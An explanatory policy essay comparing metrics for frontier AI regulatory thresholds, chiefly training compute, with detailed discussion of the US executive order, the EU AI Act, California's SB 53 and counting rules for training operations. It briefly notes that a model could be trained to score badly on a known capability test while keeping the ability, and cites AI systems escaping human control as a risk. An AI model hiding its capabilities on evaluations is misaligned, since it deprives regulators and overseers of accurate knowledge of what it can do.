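# Choosing the metric for frontier AI regulatory thresholds: training compute, training cost, company size or capability

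## What a regulatory threshold does and what it can measure

A regulatory threshold for frontier AI is the test that determines which models or companies a law covers. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of the day, such as those that run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The EU, California, New York and Illinois now have laws that place special duties on the developers of these models. The laws need a threshold because the dangers that worry legislators (help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, systems that escape human control) come mainly from a small number of models, while many companies, universities and hobbyists train AI. Lawmakers have used four measures to set thresholds: the computation used in training, the money spent on training, the size of the developer, and what the finished model can do.

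*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares some quantity with a fixed value and gives more regulatory scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. The report notes that such rules are common. US banks with $250 billion or more in consolidated assets count as systemically important and get closer supervision from the Federal Reserve. Businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue fall below the Fair Labor Standards Act's threshold for enterprise coverage and are exempt from its record-keeping duties. A frontier AI threshold has to focus a regulator's attention, as the bank rule does, and spare small firms paperwork, as the labor rule does.

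Crossing a threshold triggers different duties under different laws. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the EU's AI Act requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its large-scale risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies more on publication. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, developers must publish governance frameworks (documents that describe how they manage the risks of their models) and transparency reports, and must report critical safety incidents. Only large developers must publish the full framework, while those that make less than $500 million must publish a lighter transparency report, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

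Illinois went further in July 2026, when it enacted a law requiring covered developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the start date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later, and notes that neither California nor New York requires such audits. A badly drawn threshold does more harm when the duty is heavier, because a needless annual audit burdens a company much more than a needless notification, which takes some staff time.

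### Counting operations

The most common frontier AI thresholds are based on training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s measures speed, the number of these operations a chip can perform each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. FLOP/s would then be the car's speed.

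The two numbers that recur in legislation are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs for a week at its rated speed. At that rate a single A100 would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 and ten thousand years to reach 10^26, which is why developers spread the work over thousands of chips. Real clusters run below the rated speed, so they need more chips than this calculation implies. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation costs about $7 million for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run. These estimates use a 2024 rental price that they call rather optimistic, and they exclude staff and earlier experiments. According to the Institute for Law & AI article, 10^26 FLOP is roughly five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

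Training happens in stages, so a law that counts operations has to specify which stages it includes. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from a very large and varied body of data. The result is a foundation model, which can be adapted to many uses. Developers then improve it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, and by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for good answers or completed tasks. Running the finished model to answer a user is called inference. One answer takes very little computation compared with training, but the total over hundreds of millions of users can be many times that of the training run. Published estimates of "training compute" have usually covered only the final pretraining run, because the later stages were small beside it. That has been changing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and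 colleagues, 2026) says that reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses while answering have both grown in relative importance.

### From computation to risk

A FLOP threshold makes sense only if the amount of compute used to train a model is evidence of how dangerous the model is. Heim and Koessler break this inference into three correlations, between training compute and loss, loss and capabilities, and capabilities and risk.

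Loss measures the error in a model's predictions. Of the three, it has the firmest link with compute. Researchers have found that loss falls smoothly as developers add computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in the right proportions. These mathematical relationships, known as scaling laws, are patterns in past data and could weaken if developers changed how they build models.

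The link between loss and performance on particular tasks is rougher, because a steady fall in loss can accompany sudden gains. During the development of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, the smaller versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers argue that such jumps come from the scoring, since smooth improvement will look abrupt if a test gives credit only for exactly right answers. The Institute for Law & AI article replies that exactly right answers are often what matters, just as the number of crashes is what matters in a self-driving car. The dispute makes little difference to someone drafting a statute, because on either view a compute figure does not predict which tasks a model will be able to perform.

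Risk depends on more than capability. Heim and Koessler list other factors, including how many people might misuse a model, their means and willingness to do so, how well society can absorb an attack or a failure, and whether AI in a given field helps attackers more than defenders. For example, a model that finds software flaws is less dangerous if defenders run it first and patch the flaws. Heim and Koessler conclude that training compute is only a "very crude proxy for risk".

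Suppose, for illustration, that three links connect compute to risk, each with a correlation of 0.8, and that each stage depends only on the one before it. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. A threshold in dollars adds a link, because money must first buy compute, and lowers the correlation to about 0.41. A threshold on company revenue adds another, because a rich company may spend little on AI, and lowers it to about 0.33. A test of the model's own capabilities relies only on the last link, minus whatever the test fails to detect. Nobody has measured the real correlations, and they need not be equal. But each extra step between the metric and the harm is another place where the inference can fail, and changes in technology tend to affect one step at a time. For example, cheaper chips change how much compute a dollar buys, and better algorithms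 change how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

Where the inference fails, a law either covers a harmless model (over-inclusion) or misses a dangerous one (under-inclusion). For example, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover a film studio's video-generation model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, even if the model could not help anyone make a poison. It would miss a small company's model trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, partly on the outputs of a stronger model, even if that model could guide a beginner through making a toxin. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 FLOP would bring in the second model, along with every harmless model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

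The second kind of error has some basis in experience. The Institute for Law & AI article describes how researchers had MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program, search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. In under six hours it found tens of thousands of candidates, including known chemical weapons agents. A specialised tool like this can fall far below any threshold set for general-purpose models. California's legislature acknowledged in the findings of SB 53, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that further legislation may then be necessary.

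### Four families of metric

Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible metrics by whether they describe the developer, the cost of development, the model, or the model's effect on the world. They pair each group with an example from another field of regulation.

| Family | Example from another field | Metric for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developer-level | Employers with at most 10 staff are partly exempt from keeping logs of work injuries | Company revenue |
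| Cost-level | Plants need a permit if they can emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year, depending on the type of plant | Training compute; dollar cost of training |
| Model-level | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead | Results of capability evaluations |
| Impact-level | Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU get closer scrutiny | Number of users |

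Bommasani and colleagues put training compute in the cost family, next to dollars, because both describe the resources a developer used rather than the resulting model. The grouping is fair, but the two behave differently over time. When chips get cheaper, the price of a 10^26 FLOP training run falls and may drop below a dollar threshold, while its compute stays the same. Development spending, the total a company spends on AI over a period, falls between two families because it is a property of the company but covers only the AI part of its business. The impact family plays a smaller part in frontier law. The numbers of business users and end users are among the additional criteria that the European Commission may consider under the AI Act.

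The scheme comes with advice to start from the purpose of the law. If legislators want to protect start-ups, a threshold on revenue or head count does this directly. If they want to prevent the misuse of dangerous capabilities, the matching test is an evaluation of those capabilities, and if they are concerned about large-scale disruption, it is a measure of how widely people use the model. Training compute matches none of these purposes directly, but it became the most common metric in AI policy for practical reasons.

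### Yardsticks for a metric

Heim and Koessler name six features that make training compute useful to a regulator, then judge other metrics by the same features. Most of the criteria for comparing compute, cost, company size and capability come from their list.

A metric's link to risk matters most, for the reasons above, and measurability comes second. A developer can easily work out training compute from the model's design or from records of chip use. Capability is harder to measure because there are competing tests for the same capability, and small changes in a question's wording can shift a score. Even compute lacks an agreed accounting standard, however, and Bommasani and colleagues warn that disagreement about how to measure a quantity may stall implementation.

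Some duties only make sense early, so it matters when a metric can be measured. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and normally does so for its own budget. It can test capabilities only once it has a model, and count users only after release. A rule about how to handle training data, or how to protect a model from theft during training, is of little use if the developer learns only after training that the rule applies.

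The two analyses lean in different directions on whether outsiders can verify the figure. Heim and Koessler regard capabilities as much harder to verify than compute, since a cloud provider can see how many chips a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs. Bommasani and colleagues observe that an outsider may be able to repeat an evaluation, while checking compute requires a view into the developer's computing resources. The answer depends largely on who is checking and when. A researcher with access to a released model can rerun a test, but before release only the developer, its cloud provider and any evaluator it has let in have anything to check. So far the advantage of compute is mostly potential. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the compute rules it surveyed, including those of the EU and the former US executive order, all relied on figures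 that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical way to confirm them. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a rule may have little effect if companies decide for themselves whether it covers them, citing earlier AI policy in New York that left the decision to companies.

Compute has a clearer advantage in being hard to game. If the design and training method stay the same, a developer that cuts compute to stay under a threshold gets a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted. With a known capability test, a developer can train the model to do badly while leaving the underlying ability intact. Developers can still evade a compute threshold, for example by outsourcing part of the work or using creative accounting for what counts toward the total.

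The sixth feature in the list is what Heim and Koessler call cost-tracking, which means that the metric rises with the developer's spending. A threshold based on such a metric will tend not to burden small developers such as start-ups and academics.

Stability over time should be added to the six because statutes are slow to amend. Heim and Koessler touch on it when they call compute durable and note that benchmarks may quickly become outdated. The capability that a fixed number stands for can change, more developers can reach that number as prices fall, and a test can stop distinguishing between models once most of them pass it. Bommasani and colleagues accordingly ask for a way to replace the metric itself as well as a way to update its value.

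These criteria conflict, most sharply measurability and the link to risk. Metrics that are easy to measure early are usually only loosely tied to harm, while those closer to it are expensive to measure and available late. Heim and Koessler propose matching the duty to the metric. A crude metric can trigger cheap duties, such as notification and testing, and the test results can then determine whether the developer owes costly safeguards. They add that stricter duties call for a higher threshold, other things being equal. An annual audit of the Illinois kind is harder to place, because it is a form of scrutiny, which a crude metric may reasonably trigger, but an expensive one. Brundage and colleagues, who favor auditing, expect that some small start-ups without the capacity for even a basic audit might not launch their products.

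## Training compute: the 10^25 and 10^26 lines

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 became the first rule to set a training compute threshold, at 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act followed in 2024 with a threshold of 10^25. Both rules rely on developers being able to estimate the compute used in a training run, which they can do from the model's design or from the hardware that trains it.

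### Two ways to count

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, the computer makes two passes for each token. In the forward pass the model predicts the next token, and each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass the computer works out how much each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much arithmetic. Together the two passes cost about six operations per parameter per token:

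training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23 operations. This is close to the estimate of 3 × 10^23 that *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* quotes. The formula holds for a dense model, in which every token passes through every parameter. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the calculation has to count only those active parameters, which can be a small fraction of the total.

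The hardware method multiplies four quantities:

training compute ≈ chips × rated speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that the chips achieve on training arithmetic. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another.

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that it released in July 2024, to apply both methods.

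| | From the model | From the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 405 billion parameters; 15.6 trillion tokens | 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips; utilisation of 38% to 43% |
| Other factor | 6 operations per parameter per token | Rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second |
| Result | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

Meta reports 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The hardware-based estimate is 10% to 25% higher, probably because the chip-hours include time lost to faults and restarts. Both figures put the model above the EU line of 10^25 and below the American line of 10^26. Without the utilisation figure, the chip-hours would not be enough to tell which side of 10^26 the model was on, because 30.84 million chip-hours at full rated speed come to 1.1 × 10^26 operations.

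Heim and Koessler recommend calculating compute from the model. They consider the lack of a standard method unimportant because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year, and at that pace the gap between the two Llama results equals one or two months of growth. That is a fair answer for a regulator looking at the whole field, but a developer whose run comes out at 0.9 × 10^26 by one method and 1.1 × 10^26 by the other needs to know which method the law uses.

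### Executive Order 14110

The order (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "potential dual-use foundation models". It defined these models by their capabilities, covering those that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks or evading human control. Companies had to report their training plans, their protections against theft, who held the model's parameters, and the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to draw out dangerous behavior.

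The Secretary was to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. Until then, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as gene and protein sequences.

A separate line applied to computing clusters, regardless of how they were used. It covered machines in a single data center with fast connections between them and a theoretical maximum capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI, which is about 100,000 H100 chips. Such a cluster running at its full rated speed would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. Owners of smaller clusters could still train a model above the 10^26 line by running them for longer. Meta trained Llama on about 16,000 H100s, a sixth of the cluster line. At the efficiency Meta achieved,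 those chips would have needed around seven months to reach 10^26 operations.

The drafters gave no reason in the order for any of these figures. Sara Hooker, then head of Cohere For AI, the research lab of the AI company Cohere, makes this one of her main complaints in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), and extends it to the EU's 10^25. The proposals circulating at the time offer the most likely explanation for 10^26. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes a group of proposals that aimed at models larger than any yet deployed. In 2023 testimony to the US Senate, published by the research organisation RAND, Jeff Alstott suggested 10^26 and Jason Matheny suggested 10^27. GPT-4's estimated compute was 2.1 × 10^25, so a line at 10^26 would exempt every existing model and cover roughly the next generation. According to Heim and Koessler,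 no developer had officially reported a model above that line as of July 2024.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. By then, California's SB 1047, introduced in February 2024, had adopted the order's 10^26 figure to define the models it covered. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, but the legislature kept the figure in SB 53 in 2025.

### How the EU arrived at 10^25

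The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model can fall into this class by having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, a total that includes some work besides pretraining. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the line.

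Negotiators settled on a compute threshold late in 2023. They had already backed extra constraints on the largest systems, and Gulf News reported that they wanted to deal with models such as GPT-4 without overburdening start-ups. Google (2023) argued in a paper on the draft that criteria such as computing power, training data and number of users were unsuitable. France and Germany were among the countries that opposed separate rules for "high-impact" models, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. Meanwhile, the European Parliament's lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, drafted four criteria with firm thresholds, according to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*.

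*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites press reports suggesting that negotiators may have lowered the threshold from above 10^26 to 10^25. A threshold above 10^26 would have excluded GPT-4, the model the negotiators had in mind, while 10^25 covered both GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. The figure therefore seems to have been based on the leading models of 2023 and set a little below the best known of them. Nobody has published a calculation showing that models become dangerous at 10^25 operations.

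Heim and Koessler defend this way of choosing a number, dividing models by their distance from the frontier. In 2024, models at the frontier had used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations, and those beyond it would use between 10^26 and 10^27. The American line targeted models beyond the frontier, where new and unpredictable abilities are most likely to appear. The EU line also included models at the frontier, which in Heim and Koessler's view may already show warning signs of some dangerous capabilities. Some developers had reported that their frontier models had no such capabilities, and governments may want to verify those claims. On this reasoning, a line has to move when the frontier does. Heim and Koessler say so about the EU rule in particular, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models without setting a date for the comparison.

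### Does compute predict capability?

The case for compute depends most heavily on scaling laws and on the looser link between loss and capability. If both hold, the largest training runs should produce the most capable models. The Transformer article *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a current model, acknowledges that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones but points out that the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute.

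Hooker replies that the relationship is uncertain and changing fast, and that some small models outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Cohere's Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Hooker also finds that on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available models, the best daily scores among models with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39% to about 77% in two years.

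These comparisons overstate the problem because they use parameters, while the laws set thresholds in operations. Llama-3 8B has few parameters, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, against 3.5 trillion for Falcon. The formula gives about 7 × 10^23 operations for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon, so Falcon used only about five times as much compute despite having 22 times as many parameters. Hooker's point still holds, though less strongly, since Falcon was the worse model despite using more compute. A threshold of 10^24 would have covered Falcon and missed Llama.

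Hooker gives several reasons for results like this one. Cleaner data lets a developer reach the same performance with a smaller training run. Fine-tuning, longer inputs, access to tools and training on the outputs of a stronger model all add ability with few extra operations. A new architecture, or basic network design, can change the relationship between compute and performance, as the transformer did for language. In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats, and a year later researchers did the same task with two processors and four graphics chips.

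All of these examples are consistent with Heim and Koessler's claim, which is that compute tracks capability for a given architecture and training algorithm. Falcon and Llama-3 came from different developers about seven months apart. A model trained with ten times the compute of another will nearly always be stronger if both were built with similar methods at about the same time. Compute is a much weaker guide when the models were built years apart, and a threshold fixed in a statute has to work across years. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described algorithmic progress as the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute.

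Hooker objects that a hard line makes sense only if someone can predict the scale at which a dangerous ability will appear, and researchers have a poor record of doing so. She agrees that some harms grow with size, since larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private information. But these effects appear far below 10^25 operations, so they don't justify setting the line there.

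Heim and Koessler think that Hooker misunderstands what the threshold is for. They would use it as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and leave harms such as bias and privacy violations to rules that apply at every scale. A filter can be useful even if it doesn't mark where danger begins, as long as most of the worrying models are above it and the duties it triggers are mild. I think this is a good defense of the threshold in Executive Order 14110, which mainly required developers to report information.

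It is weaker for the AI Act, which also requires developers above the line to reduce risks and secure their models. Heim and Koessler propose that the EU's codes of practice, which spell out how developers can comply, scale these duties according to each model's test results.

Hooker also notes that two models trained with the same compute can pose very different risks if only one has had safety training. This is a weak objection to using compute as a filter, since a regulator would find out which model is safer by testing them. Her point about improvements made after training is more serious. Hooker, like Heim and Koessler, cites research that found such improvements can help a model as much as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in training compute. Heim and Koessler suggest setting the line about ten times lower to leave room for future improvements like these. In 2024 they expected that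 these methods would not let a model surpass others pretrained with far more compute.

### Measuring the number and checking it

A developer can know its training compute before it starts training. Meta, for example, could have multiplied 405 billion parameters by 15.6 trillion tokens in advance.

Hooker's objections here are about what to count. Developers often publish models partway through training and other developers continue to train them, so no one company may know the total compute. For mixture-of-experts models, she recommends counting the operations for every expert, not only those active when the model answers. Some products combine the outputs of several separately trained models or pass a request through a chain of them, and neither founding rule makes clear whether to add their compute together. Each model might be well below the line when the total is above it. Cohere For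 AI's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on Hooker's essay, recommends that governments define more clearly how developers should calculate FLOP.

The legal definitions also have gaps. The executive order counted both integer (whole-number) and floating-point operations, while Article 51(2) mentions only floating-point operations. Heim and Koessler would have preferred the word "operations" in the AI Act, in case developers move to other kinds of arithmetic. The order's definition of a floating-point operation also included any "assignment" involving floating-point numbers. Read literally, this would count copying a value, which the standard formula leaves out.

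Most of these are drafting problems that a regulator could solve with a few pages of guidance. They do not show that compute is hard to measure in the ordinary case, where one company trains one model from start to finish.

The claim that outsiders can check the number is weaker. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, argues that cloud companies bill for chips by the hour and so can easily identify a customer's total FLOP. Hooker accepts that cloud companies might be able to infer the figure. But in the Llama example, chip-hours at the rated speed gave almost three times the true count, so a cloud company would also have to measure utilisation and know which hours went to training this model rather than to experiments or other work. Chip-hours do set an upper limit, which is enough to clear a customer whose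 total could not reach the line. A company that trains on its own chips, as Meta and Google do, has no cloud provider to check it. Hooker adds that tracing the total may be infeasible when many participants train a model together on scattered hardware.

### Who crosses the line

The last argument for a compute threshold is that only well-funded developers will cross it, so the law won't burden universities and start-ups. Heim and Koessler's cost estimates supported this in 2024, but more models cross a fixed threshold over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that only two models had used more than 10^23 operations in 2017, and more than 200 had by 2024.

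When Hooker wrote, no deployed model met the American criterion and only a handful would meet the EU's, so she argued that the rules ignored the models people were using and guarded against risks that nobody had specified. Supporters of a line beyond the frontier would reply that they intended it to cover few or no models at first, because a reporting system has to exist before the first model that needs it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that this will change, with a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028.

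A single compute threshold also treats different kinds of model unequally. Hooker points out that a multilingual model needs more compute than a single-language model to perform equally well in each language. A developer that serves speakers of smaller languages may therefore cross the threshold without having built anything more dangerous. Models that write computer code typically need less compute than general language models, so the same threshold may not cover them.

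### Biological models

The argument from scaling laws is weakest for models that specialise in biology. Heim and Koessler distinguish narrow biological tools, such as AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, from language models trained on large amounts of biological sequence data, such as ESM3. Narrow tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute that general-purpose models do, and their capabilities depend much more on data quality. There is little research on scaling laws for either kind. A threshold of 10^26 operations is therefore almost no guide to their capabilities, since the most capable biological tool in the world could use a hundredth of that compute or less. Article 51 does not fill this gap because it covers only general-purpose models.

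The executive order set a separate line of 10^23 operations for biological models to deal with this, but the lower line lost most of the advantages that compute thresholds have elsewhere. At Heim and Koessler's prices, 10^23 operations would cost about $70,000, within reach of a university laboratory. By mid-2024 xTrimoPGLM, a model of protein sequences, had already exceeded the line by a factor of six, and many others were within a factor of ten of it. Hooker saw no sign that these models were decidedly riskier than earlier ones. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds for general-purpose models, were unsure whether one made sense in biology.

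The lower line was also easier to avoid, because it applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequence data. Hooker notes that a developer could keep such data below half of the total and face only the general threshold. She includes Galactica-120B, which Meta trained on scientific text, among the models with biological abilities that would probably have escaped the lower line. A regulator would have trouble checking the proportions, since that requires access to copies of the model saved at different stages of training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an analysis finding that a model trained with less than 10^26 operations could take in every known protein sequence and still avoid both of the order's lines, as long as most of its training data was something else.

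## Which computation counts toward the total

Even if a developer counts its operations accurately, whether its model exceeds a legal threshold can depend on which work counts as training. Suppose it uses 8 × 10^25 operations to pretrain a base model, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data (training material written by a model). Pretraining alone is below a threshold of 10^26 operations, but the total for all three, 1.3 × 10^26, is above it.

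Other computation might also count toward the total. Developers run experiments before a large run, and they sometimes abandon a run partway or train several versions and keep the best. Some train a teacher model, whose outputs the final model learns to imitate. Others merge the parameters of two existing models or start a large model from the parameters of a smaller one.

### SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

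According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the 10^26 operations in California's SB 53 include the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, similarly counts the original run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification" that the developer applies to an earlier model.

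Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning therefore count in full under both texts. It is less clear whether the computation used to generate synthetic data counts, because neither rule mentions it. A developer could argue that generating the data comes before the training run, and a regulator could reply that the run would be impossible without the data. Abandoned runs and teacher models are harder to fit into the wording, since both rules refer to a single original run and the developer's later work on that model.

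The FRONTIER Act's definition of "substantial modification" suits disclosure duties but not counting training operations. It covers any significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature, that calls for a new risk assessment. Releasing a model's parameters takes no training compute, and the definition assumes that the model is already a frontier model, which the count is supposed to establish. The bill requires the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write criteria for the term within 180 days, and those could fix the problem.

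It is also unclear when a company that adapts someone else's model becomes a frontier developer. The Future of Privacy Forum quotes SB 53 as covering entities that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, and the House bill uses similar words. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and fine-tunes it with another 10^22. The bill's wording leaves open whether the original run counts toward the start-up's version. If it does, the start-up has trained a frontier model, but if only the start-up's own operations count, it is far below the 10^26 threshold.

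### The European Commission's rules

The recitals, the explanatory text at the start of the EU's AI Act, list pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples of what counts toward the cumulative total in Article 51. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the details. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

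Developers must generally count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the operations used to generate all 100, because it needed them all to find the best ones.

When a developer merges models or starts from existing parameters, its total includes the compute that went into the earlier models. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10^24 operations each takes almost no computation, but the result counts as 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the EU threshold of 10^25. The Commission does not address how to count models that share a base. If both models came from one base trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, and each received 10^24 operations of further training, counting the base once would give a total of 7 × 10^24.

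The problem Hooker raises about products that combine several models' outputs arises in practice. Harned's note for the law firm Fenwick, *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, describes a system of six openly available models that together outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4o on one benchmark.

The European Commission leaves out several kinds of work:

- evaluations and red-teaming that do not improve the model
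- research and failed experiments that help only through what the staff learn from them
- training a teacher model
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- repeating calculations to save memory
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data

The last exclusion has no exception for data the developer published itself. A developer could lower its total by releasing its synthetic data, though this would also give the data to its competitors.

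Computation used after release also counts, because the Commission treats everything a developer does to its own model after the start of the large pretraining run as development of the same model. The developer must estimate the total before that run begins and keep monitoring it. For example, if a model had used 9 × 10^24 operations at release and each update took 6 × 10^23, the second update would bring the total past 10^25, and the developer would have to notify the Commission.

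Developers may calculate compute from the model or from the hardware if they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. The two estimates for Llama 3.1 differ by less than that, so either would be acceptable. The margin is wide for a law with a sharp threshold, since a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could have used 1.04 × 10^25.

### Counting the whole project

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for a broader count in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. They propose seven principles for counting both compute and cost, mainly to prevent developers from moving work into exempt categories.

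Casper and colleagues' first principle is to count all the technical work a developer does on a project, including teacher models, data preparation, discarded versions and arithmetic the model did not strictly need, such as multiplications by zero. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had recommended in 2024 that developers count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded versions and repeated calculations. Casper and colleagues think this would let developers omit large parts of the process. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so that partners cannot divide a project to stay below a threshold.

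They exempt the compute behind models and data that developers get free from others, because that compute is often impossible to trace and anyone can use the same resources. A regulator might still count the compute behind resources that the same developer released recently, for instance in the six months before the project began. Otherwise a developer could publish a half-finished model and continue training it without counting the earlier compute. This rule would also close the gap in the EU's treatment of synthetic data.

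The other exemption is for work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests or testing it for national security risks. If this work counted, a developer near the threshold would have a reason to do less of it. Developers may label ordinary training as safety work, so they would have to justify the exemption in a way an auditor could check.

The remaining four principles concern how to report the figures and set the thresholds:

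- Developers may use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, as when they buy answers from another company's model.
- They must submit an itemised report that explains their estimates and exemptions, so that regulators can spot problems and developers take more care.
- Compute and cost should have separate thresholds, because a developer can trade one for the other. Data that people write is expensive but takes no compute, while data that a model writes is cheap but takes a lot.
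- Regulators should update the thresholds and counting rules regularly, for example every three or six months, because the technology changes quickly.

Casper and colleagues disagree most sharply with the Commission over whether to count discarded work. If a developer trains four versions of a model with 3 × 10^25 operations each and releases the best, Casper and colleagues would count 1.2 × 10^26 operations, while counting only the released version gives 3 × 10^25. The smaller figure better indicates the model's abilities, since choosing the best of four runs does not give the same gain as one run four times as large. The larger figure is harder to manipulate, but someone has to decide which experiments belong to which model when a company's research contributes to several. Casper and colleagues accept that some of these decisions will be ambiguous.

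Counting more kinds of computation also makes an existing threshold stricter. Both thresholds seem to be based on estimates that mostly covered only pretraining, so smaller models will cross them if a law broadens the count but keeps the same number.

### One model under four counts

The model from the start of this section used 8 × 10^25 operations for pretraining, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 for synthetic data generation. The table compares each count with 10^26. The EU's threshold is 10^25, so pretraining alone would exceed it.

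| Rule | What counts | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Base run | 8 × 10^25 | No |
| SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act, if synthetic data is left out | Base run and reinforcement learning | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes |
| EU guidelines, if the synthetic data is private | All three | 1.3 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Casper and colleagues | All three, plus any teacher model and discarded versions, minus safety-only work | 1.3 × 10^26 before those adjustments | Yes, unless safety-only work takes at least 3 × 10^25 |

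Reinforcement learning puts this model over the threshold whether or not synthetic data counts. If the developer had used only 1.5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the American total would be 9.5 × 10^25 without synthetic data and 1.15 × 10^26 with it, and whether the law applied would depend on how a lawyer read "original training run".

### When another company modifies the model

The AI Act also places lighter duties, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy, on providers of general-purpose models below the 10^25 line. The European Commission's indicator that a model is general-purpose is 10^23 training operations combined with the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. This count includes only operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters, so it is narrower than the cumulative total.

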